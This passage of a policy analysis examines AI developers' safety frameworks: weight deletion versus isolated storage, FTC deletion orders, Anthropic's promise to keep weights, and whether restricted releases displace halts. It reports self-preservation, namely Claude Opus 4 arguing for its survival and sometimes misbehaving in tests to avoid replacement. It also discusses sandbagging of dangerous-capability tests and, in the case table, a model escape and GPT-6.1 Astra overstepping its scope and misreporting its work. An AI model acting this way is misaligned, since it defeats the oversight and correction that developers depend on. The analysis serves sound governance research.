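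The developer could instead move the weights to an isolated network, as Anthropic's policy suggested. The network does only one job, so it needs less software and fewer people with access, which gives thieves fewer ways in. If this cuts the monthly chance of theft to 0.1%, the six-month chance is about 0.6%. Deletion is then better than isolated storage only if a theft would do more than about $84 billion of harm.

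| Harm if thieves take the model | Expected harm, ordinary storage | Expected harm, isolated storage | Cost of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $293 million | $30 million | $500 million |
| $30 billion | $1.76 billion | $180 million | $500 million |
| $100 billion | $5.85 billion | $599 million | $500 million |

The middle row could describe a model whose theft has a one in ten chance of leading to a $300 billion catastrophe. (Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) Deleting that model would be much better than leaving it on ordinary systems, but isolated storage would be better still unless the network cost more than $320 million. Anthropic could therefore expect deletion to be rare, since it would require either a model whose theft would be extremely harmful or a company unable to run even one secure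 network.

Securing the weights is easier for a company that stops using the model altogether. It can encrypt them, put them on drives with no network connection and divide the key among several people. A leading developer could almost certainly do this within a few days. Securing a model that is still in use is harder, because every server that runs it needs a usable copy. The company would then be under commercial pressure to keep offering the product, but it could satisfy the rule by withdrawing the model and storing the weights offline.

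If the required security takes two years instead of six months, the chance of theft from isolated storage rises to about 2.4%, and deletion becomes worthwhile at about $21 billion. Isolated storage therefore works well for a short delay but less well when nobody knows how to build the required security.

The calculation also includes harm to everyone, while the company pays the whole cost of deletion. If lawsuits and lost business would make the company bear only 5% of the harm, and it considered only its own losses, it would keep the model on ordinary systems unless a theft would do more than about $171 billion of damage. This is a good reason to write the rule in advance and to have someone other than the chief executive apply it.

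The monthly chance of theft is the least reliable estimate because nobody can measure it well. An executive who wants to keep a model can easily find reasons to believe it is 0.1% rather than 1%. That tenfold error would matter more than a threefold error in the cost of retraining.

### Orders to delete models in consumer law

American regulators have required companies to destroy models, though for a different reason. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had deceptively collected from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from that data. The company had already filed for bankruptcy, so the order had little practical effect.

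Everalbum ran a photo storage app and had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition technology. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete, within 90 days, the models and algorithms it had developed wholly or partly from those pictures, and to confirm the deletion in writing. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

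The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is slightly closer to AI safety. Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed or confronted some of them. The FTC barred the company for five years from using such systems for security. It also ordered Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

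In these cases the FTC mainly wanted to take away what companies had gained from mishandling people's data. A company could usually build the same kind of model again with data it had obtained properly. Under Anthropic's rule, a new model with the same abilities would have needed the same security, wherever its data came from.

The FTC orders are still useful examples of how to write a deletion rule. Everalbum had to delete even models developed only partly from the data, and had a deadline for doing so. Rite Aid had to seek the deletion of copies held by others. Anthropic's rule had none of these details. The FTC can take a company to court for disobeying an order, whereas nobody could have forced Anthropic to carry out its voluntary policy.

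However, these precedents do not show that deletion would be practical for a frontier model, because the models involved were far cheaper to replace and the FTC still had to rely largely on the companies to find every copy.

### The promise to keep weights

In November 2025, even though the deletion rule was still in force, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses significantly inside the company from that date on.

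Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping model weights. Some users value a particular model and lose something when it disappears. Researchers may want to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic also cited model welfare, the possibility that a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally. It is unsure whether Claude does, and keeping the weights lets Anthropic act later if it learns more.

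The remaining reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it learned the company was going to take it offline and replace it. It usually preferred legitimate means, but sometimes misbehaved if the scenario left it no other way to avoid replacement. Anthropic hoped models would have less reason to resist retirement if it did not mean destruction.

A drawback of deleting models that test as too dangerous is that a model that wants to survive has a reason to do badly on the tests deliberately. OpenAI has found that it probably could not reliably catch GPT-6 Astra doing this covertly. There is no evidence that any model has hidden its abilities because of Anthropic's deletion rule. Locking a model away instead of deleting it could also give it a reason to resist, though probably a weaker one.

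The two commitments conflicted only if Anthropic could not protect a released model even with interim measures. In that case, its policy required it to delete the model, while the November promise required it to preserve the model. The promise did not cover unreleased models that staff had barely used, so Anthropic could have deleted those without breaking either commitment. For released models, secure offline storage would have satisfied both.

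In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic repeated its promise but added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. The exception would presumably also cover a model that the company could not protect from theft, though Anthropic did not say so.

The formal conflict ended in February, when version 3.0 dropped the deletion rule. Anthropic now has a public commitment to keep weights and none to destroy them. That is reasonable if its security is good, but the company has to guard the weights of every released model indefinitely. Even at a 0.1% monthly chance of theft, the chance over ten years is about 11%. A ten-year-old model will probably be much less useful to a thief than newer ones, so the harm from a theft should fall over time. The harm from biological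 weapons may fall more slowly, because help that was good enough to make a pathogen in 2026 would still be good enough in 2036.

### Whether any developer has done it

No frontier developer is publicly known to have deleted a model's weights because the model was too dangerous. Developers probably delete snapshots and failed experiments routinely to save storage, and they regularly retire old models from sale. Neither is a response to risk, and retiring a model usually leaves its weights intact.

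Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 Security Standard from the day it released Claude Opus 4, so it never had to apply its deletion rule. This is weak evidence about what a developer would do if it could not protect a dangerous model. A company might also keep a deletion secret, since announcing it would reveal that the company had built a dangerous model and had poor security.

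## Whether intermediate options make halts rarer

Full halts have been as hard to find as deletions. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped both using a model and training others as capable. Without milder measures to choose from, they might have done so, or they might have released the models with no restrictions. The milder measures reduced risk if they replaced unrestricted releases, but probably increased it if they replaced halts.

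### The cases side by side

| Case | Risk | What the text then in force required | Option used | What stopped anyway | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 safeguards | Restricted version, with exemptions for trusted users | Nothing | Open-ended | No end announced |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyberattacks | Safeguards before release | Tiered access | Full API access, at first | Open-ended | No end announced |
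| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | Nothing | Access for selected organisations | General release | Nine weeks | Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted model of the same class |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Safeguards for biology and chemistry only | Restricted version for the public, fuller version for trusted users | Nothing | Open-ended, but looser from September | No end announced |
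| Suspension of both models, June 2026 | A bypass of Fable's safeguards | Nothing, but the government ordered it | De-deployment | All access | 18 days | Government approval |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Cyberattacks | If Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards | Partial pause, then a restricted version with tiered access | Some training and internal use | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI judged its new controls adequate |
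| Escape during training, September 2026 | Unauthorised action by a model | A review of safeguards, but no pause | Partial pause | Work with tools on the most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI judged its repairs adequate |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeding its authorised scope and misreporting its work | OpenAI cited no threshold | Withheld release | The October launch | Open-ended | No end announced |
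| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Theft of weights, misalignment | Nothing | Partial pause | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Due to end when Anthropic is satisfied |

Only OpenAI's rule for Critical models, which applied to Astra, came close to requiring a halt. In the other cases, the framework required nothing, a review, or safeguards the company already had. Most of the stopping happened where no framework required it. The cases therefore provide very little evidence about whether intermediate options replace the halts that frameworks require.

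Restrictions on customers also lasted much longer than pauses in training. Several have run for months with no end date, while OpenAI's training pauses ended within weeks. A company can leave classifiers and identity checks in place that long because it can still sell the model. But the options that are easiest to sustain do little to prevent theft of the model or harmful action by the model itself.

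Except in the June suspension, the company that imposed a restriction also decided when to lift it. The government followed a more structured process to restore access to Fable. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that access returned in stages that depended on evidence, and that existing rules on stopping AI contain almost nothing about this kind of restoration.

### Why options might displace halts

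The argument is that a company whose only choices are a halt and an unrestricted release has to defend an unattractive decision either way. If it could add a classifier or vet its users instead, it could keep most of its revenue and still say that it responded to the danger. Executives who might reluctantly have accepted a halt would then no longer have to consider one.

OpenAI's preparations for cyber risk fit this account. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models improved their scores on a set of hacking challenges from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach High and said it was preparing a programme for trusted users. About two months later, it released its first High model in cybersecurity and started the programme on the same day. By then, a halt was very unlikely.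 However, the frameworks are supposed to encourage companies to prepare safeguards before a model needs them, so it would be unreasonable to criticise OpenAI for doing so.

The stronger part of the argument is that the company itself judges whether an option is good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was a clear policy of putting development on hold if the company could not achieve the necessary safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on it, with 50% each, and the other eight got 25% or less.

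Another criterion was whether companies set measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. These standards matter more for displacement than the wording about pauses does. A promise to halt when safeguards are insufficient does little to constrain a company that never states what "insufficient" means, because the company can nearly always find some restriction that seems adequate.

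Competition then gives companies a reason to loosen the restrictions. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry. Meta, for instance, promised to stop development only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so the promise might no longer apply once a rival had a similar model. Ending a full halt early would attract attention, but outsiders may struggle to notice when a company relaxes a classifier by a few percentage points at a time, as with Fable's safeguards.

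The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects Anthropic to use rivals' worse behaviour as an almost universal excuse for going ahead when stopping would require a large sacrifice. He also thinks that accepting this reasoning makes other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. If so, halts would become rarer even at companies that had not changed their own frameworks.

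The evidence supports each step of this argument better than it supports the conclusion. Companies have measures that are cheaper than a halt, judge those measures themselves, and have loosened some of them. But to show that these measures replace halts, one would also have to show that a company would otherwise have halted.

### What companies might do without options

Defenders of intermediate options reply that a company without such options would probably not halt. It might release the model anyway, avoid declaring that the model had crossed a threshold, or drop the commitment.

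Companies have had little to stop them from releasing anyway. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation and say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company with billions in revenue would not halt to avoid such a fine, though it might care about its reputation.

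Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thought there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the policy, set up a prediction market on the question, and Mowshowitz reported that the market's probability had fallen to about 0% by April 2026. It would probably have fallen whether Anthropic had never been willing to pause or intermediate options had made pausing unnecessary, so the fall does not favour either explanation much.

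There is better evidence that companies have an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, as Williams and Freund describe. Anthropic and OpenAI made precautionary declarations for Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex when they had affordable safeguards ready, and OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical only after building the controls. In all three cases, the company could declare the danger without giving up the product. This suggests that intermediate options make companies more honest about what their models can do, which helps governments and rivals even if the options are imperfect.

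The third possibility, dropping the commitment, has happened, but it fits the reply less well than it first appears to. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause even though version 2.2 of its policy already had interim measures and a withdrawal rule. Those options may have failed to save the promise because they covered only the ASL-3 safeguards, while Anthropic's main worry was security against states, for which it had no easy substitute. Mowshowitz reads Holden Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic should not slow down merely because it can't prevent theft of its weights, even if its models can greatly speed up AI research. If that is Anthropic's position, a milder option for that problem would replace a release rather than a halt.

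Williams and Freund also conclude from Anthropic's collective action argument that if no company can reasonably stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In March, they thought its efforts fell short of what this argument implied. Amodei's legislative proposals in November partly addressed this criticism.

The reply also assumes that stopping is very expensive, which may be less true of short pauses. Scripps News reported that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the announcement came as the company faced mounting criticism from people in AI safety whom it had once counted as its closest allies. A pause that answers such criticism may help a company recruit staff and influence legislation. Amodei argues that candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices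 and that competitors then copy those practices.

This benefit would probably shrink as a pause got longer. Mowshowitz has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week pause before a single training run, with sales continuing, does not seem long or expensive enough to meet those conditions.

### A calculation with ten threshold crossings

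Fewer halts do not necessarily mean more risk. A simple calculation with invented figures shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose companies cross ten capability thresholds. Each unrestricted release after a crossing adds one unit of risk, and a halt adds none. If the companies can only halt or release without restrictions, and they halt three times, the other seven crossings add seven units of risk.

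Now suppose that they also have intermediate options. They halt once, make seven restricted releases and still make two unrestricted ones. If each restricted release carries a fraction r of the risk of an unrestricted one, the total risk is 2 + 7r units. At r = 0.3, the total is 4.1 units, so risk falls by about 40% even though they halt once instead of three times.

The options help because they replace five unrestricted releases and only two halts. Each replaced release reduces risk by 1 − r, and each replaced halt increases it by r. The gains and losses are equal when 5(1 − r) = 2r, or r = 5/7, about 0.71. If r is higher, meaning the restrictions work less well, the options increase total risk. At r = 0.9, total risk would be 8.3 units.

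The result depends on which halts the options replace. Companies would presumably save halts for their most dangerous models. If the two models they would have halted are each five times as dangerous as the others, releasing them with restrictions adds 10r units instead of 2r, and the total becomes 2 + 15r. The options then reduce risk only if r is below a third.

The result is just as sensitive to how often the companies would have halted without intermediate options. If they would have halted seven times in ten, the total without options would be only 3 units, and restrictions would have to remove about 86% of the risk to be worthwhile.

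| Assumption | Total without options | Total with options | Total with options at r = 0.3 | Options reduce risk if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three halts without options | 7 | 2 + 7r | 4.1 | 0.71 |
| Three halts, and the two that disappear involve models five times as dangerous | 7 | 2 + 15r | 6.5 | 0.33 |
| Seven halts without options | 3 | 2 + 7r | 4.1 | 0.14 |

Nobody has measured r for a real release. If harm were proportional to the time that public jailbreaks are available, Anthropic's estimate for Opus 4 (at most one day in every five to ten) would put r at 0.1 to 0.2 for this route to misuse. The true value would be much higher if an attacker needed a working jailbreak for only one day.

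The value also differs between risks. A classifier may greatly reduce misuse by novices while leaving the risk of theft almost unchanged, so r is close to 1 for theft. With r = 1, the calculation gives 9 units with options and 7 without, because nine models are in service instead of seven. The real difference would be smaller because a halted model can also be stolen, though it is easier to protect in offline storage.

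The companies' record in 2026 suggests that they would rarely have halted even without intermediate options. If so, restricted releases have probably reduced the risk of misuse. They are much less likely to have reduced the risk that a model acts harmfully during training or internal use. A company that restricts a release but continues its research as before does very little about that second risk.

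The calculation also counts a halt as lost if an intermediate option displaces it, though the option might only postpone the halt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives some idea of how much timing matters by modeling a 12-month pause in which a company puts more of its resources into safety research and then resumes development at its earlier pace. In one scenario, where all the safety knowledge gained before a rapid advance in AI remains useful afterwards, starting the pause immediately is best and lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points.

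If only half the knowledge remains useful and safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, it is better to wait about nine months before pausing. But waiting raises the benefit only from 44.8 to 47.9 points. A company could use intermediate measures to buy time for a better pause, but in this model it would gain little and would still have to pause. These figures depend heavily on the assumed scenario, and the model does not cover whether having intermediate options makes a company less likely to pause later.

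### Graded responses in regulation and shared resources

Older research on regulation supports the idea that a single drastic response tends to go unused. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe a pyramid of enforcement, in which a regulator begins with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if a firm does not cooperate, and can finally suspend or revoke its licence. They argue that an agency whose only power is to close a business will rarely use it, because closure would be politically unacceptable for all but the worst offences, and that firms ignore the threat because they know this.

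This is close to the reply to the displacement argument, but Ayres and Braithwaite add that persuasion works at the bottom of the pyramid because firms believe the regulator will move up if they refuse. Intermediate steps make the severe sanction rarer by making it unnecessary, but they lose much of their force if nobody expects that sanction. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, so its milder protections are no longer backed by a stated commitment to halt.

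The comparison with company frameworks does not hold because the pyramid relies on a regulator to put pressure on a firm that would rather avoid it, whereas a developer enforces its own framework. If its classifier fails, the executives who chose the classifier decide whether to take a stronger measure, and they lose money if they do. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that firms could exploit self-regulation. They proposed that the state approve and enforce the rules firms wrote for themselves, and that public interest groups have enough information and power to challenge the regulator. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's gives outsiders that kind of power.

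A regulator moves up the pyramid when a firm behaves badly, and can start gently because a first offence is usually tolerable. A developer following a safety framework responds instead to what a model can do, and the first serious misuse of a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. Starting with the mildest measure and waiting for it to fail makes sense only when there is some warning of the danger.

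The American government has been the closest thing to an outside enforcer, but it has had few intermediate sanctions. In June it used an export control against Fable 5. Perez also reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, and that the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements. In an executive order signed the week before the Fable directive, the government had expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval of new models. It could therefore request cooperation or use an instrument designed for another purpose. A regulator with graded powers might have required Anthropic to fix the classifier without restricting vetted users.

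Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes graduated sanctions in communities that had managed shared forests, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. First-time offenders usually paid a small penalty, while persistent offenders faced much harsher ones. In some Japanese villages, a guard might settle a minor offence for a little cash or sake. Small penalties let people make an occasional mistake in a bad year without leaving the arrangement. They also reassured everyone else that someone was watching for violations.

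By analogy, a company that is two months late with a safeguard should face a consequence it can accept, because a harsher one might lead it to abandon its framework. But Ostrom's villagers could see who was cutting wood, and the people who imposed the penalties depended on the same forest. AI developers can't easily observe one another's training runs and have no agreed power to punish a rival, and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in the rules.

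Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett address the problem of rivals more directly in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its research and development. Other developers receive notice and pause related work. They resume only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety conditions. Companies could take part voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or because the law requires it.

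Such a scheme would weaken the case for displacement by making a pause less harmful to a developer compared with the milder options, since the developer would lose revenue but not its place in the race. The scheme would have to work quickly or include China. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at about six to 12 months, so a shared American pause of two months would use up a sixth to a third of it. Competition law could also treat an agreement to delay products as collusion.

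Perez reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers called in July for an international ability to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". But OpenAI's September pause did not oblige Anthropic or any other developer to pause too. Instead, the frameworks still mostly let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones.

### Why the evidence can't settle the question

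No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly test whether intermediate options make halts rarer. The closest work scores what companies promise, models the value of a pause, or examines how often people stop AI systems that are already causing harm.

Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories classified independently. He found no stop in about 80% of them. Where somebody could have stopped the system but did not, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. This suggests stops can be rare for reasons unrelated to milder options. But most of these incidents involved systems in ordinary use, not a frontier developer deciding whether to continue training, and the analysis does not show how often a milder measure replaced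 a stop.

The record of frontier developers is much smaller. The nine decisions in the table all come from two companies, and several concern the same or closely related models, so they are not nine independent tests. The table also includes only decisions that became public, so it would omit a training run that a company quietly stopped or a threshold that it decided not to declare. These omissions could bias the record in either direction.

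Companies themselves supply most of the evidence about what they stopped and why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessment of developers' compliance with their frameworks as limited, partly because little information is public and there are no standardised audits. It also cites a study that found uneven compliance with earlier voluntary commitments. The scores from Stelling and colleagues measure what companies wrote in 2025, not what they did. A company could still halt when it needed to despite having a weak written framework, or change a strong one, as Anthropic did.

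All the pauses in the table happened in 2026, when companies had more intermediate options than before. The increase in both is better explained by more dangerous models, which led companies to develop more options and to pause more often, than by the options making pauses more common. Any comparison between years would have to account for how dangerous the models were.

The pauses followed incidents as well as findings about thresholds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the August pause to both the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI might have paused for either reason alone. The September pause followed an escape during training, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. A real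 attack creates victims, press coverage and legal risk, none of which necessarily follows from a high test score. The two pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop because a model had crossed a threshold if nothing had yet gone wrong.

Most importantly, nobody can observe what the companies would have done without intermediate options. If Anthropic could not have limited access to Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, it might have kept the model entirely private or sold it to everyone, and the public record is consistent with either.

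Better records could reduce the uncertainty. Before testing a model, a company could write down what it would do if the model crossed a threshold and no restriction was adequate. It could then record whether staff proposed a halt, why the executives chose something else, and what result would make them reconsider. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could check these records without publishing sensitive details. Companies might write what they wanted evaluators to read, so the records would be more convincing if they included the original messages and drafts. Even a few such cases would reveal more about whether intermediate options displace halts than another comparison of published frameworks.
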